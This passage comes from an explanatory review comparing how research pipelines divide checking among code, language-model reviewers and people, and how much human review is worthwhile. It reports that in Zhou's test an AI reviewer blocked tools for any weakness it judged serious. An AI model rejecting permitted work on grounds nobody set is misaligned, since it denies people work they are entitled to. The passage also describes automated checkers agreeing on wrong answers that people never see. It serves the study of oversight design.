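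They built the agent only once, so it is unclear how much the result depended on luck. They propose rebuilding the agent with the same rubric and cases whenever the underlying model changes, but they haven't tested this.

Dong and Chen's CrossAudit gives people a more precise role in disputes. Fixed code runs first, and no language model may overrule a failure. A reviewing model can block work only by citing a rule that a person wrote, and the system records its other objections as advice. If the generator and the reviewer still disagree after three rounds, a person decides. Requiring a written rule would prevent many of the rejections in Zhou's test, where the reviewer could block a tool for any weakness it considered serious. However, the reviewer also cannot block work for a serious fault that the rules don't cover.

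The five arrangements delegate different decisions:

| Arrangement | Code decides | Language models decide | People decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta (Sankaralingam) | Whether the program has valid syntax | Whether the specification and program are sound, and which version is best | The general rules for all papers |
| Astrophysics pipeline (Zhou) | Whether tests pass and numbers have a recorded origin | Whether a tool is correct and well tested | Which tools to trust permanently |
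| Code translation (Shen and colleagues) | Whether a translation compiles and runs cleanly | Whether it does the intended work | The criteria for the second check |
| AgentBuild (Shin and colleagues) | Three of the 11 criteria | The other eight | The criteria, cases and procedures |
| CrossAudit (Dong and Chen) | Whether work passes the scripted checks | Whether it breaks a written rule | The rules and unresolved disputes |

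People also have to label the samples used to measure a checker's error rates. If another language model supplies the labels, any error it shares with the checker will go unnoticed.

### How much should people review?

The main arguments for more automation are cost and scale. Rosetta took a median of 73 minutes and about $39 per paper, while the human evaluators spent three to seven hours on each, including reading time. Yang and colleagues mention a fully automated research system that completed 100 papers in 228 hours. One person working at the pace of Rosetta's evaluators would need 300–700 hours to review that many.

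Human work has errors too. A human-written function in Zhou's trusted toolkit was dropping the data from one of the telescope's three detectors. Strict automatic review may also make cheaper generators usable. All five of DeepSeek V4 Flash's attempts at one tool passed Zhou's checks, at a median cost of $6.50, compared with seven of ten for Claude Sonnet 5, at a median of $82. The samples are small, and DeepSeek made less extensive changes, so these results don't show that it writes better code.

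The case for more human review is that automated checkers can agree on a wrong answer. Sending people only the disputed cases saves time, but they will miss these errors. Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 epidemic models. Its checkers accept 900 and disagree about 100, but 45 of the accepted models are wrong. Someone who reviews only the 100 disputed models will see none of those 45.

Reviewing a random sample of accepted models is a practical compromise. A sample of 60 from the 900 has a more than 95% chance of including at least one of the 45 wrong models. Reviewing 60 models would take 180–420 hours at three to seven hours each, compared with 2,700–6,300 hours for all 900. The review would show that the checkers have a problem, but most of the wrong models would remain in use until somebody looked for them.

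Sampling is therefore reasonable when each model matters little and people can correct mistakes later. If a country will use a single model to decide how many vaccines to buy, an epidemiologist should review that model even if it passes every automated check. When the epidemiologist finds a fault, the developers can add it to the set of planted faults. If they can state an exact rule for the fault, they can also have code check for it in every later model.
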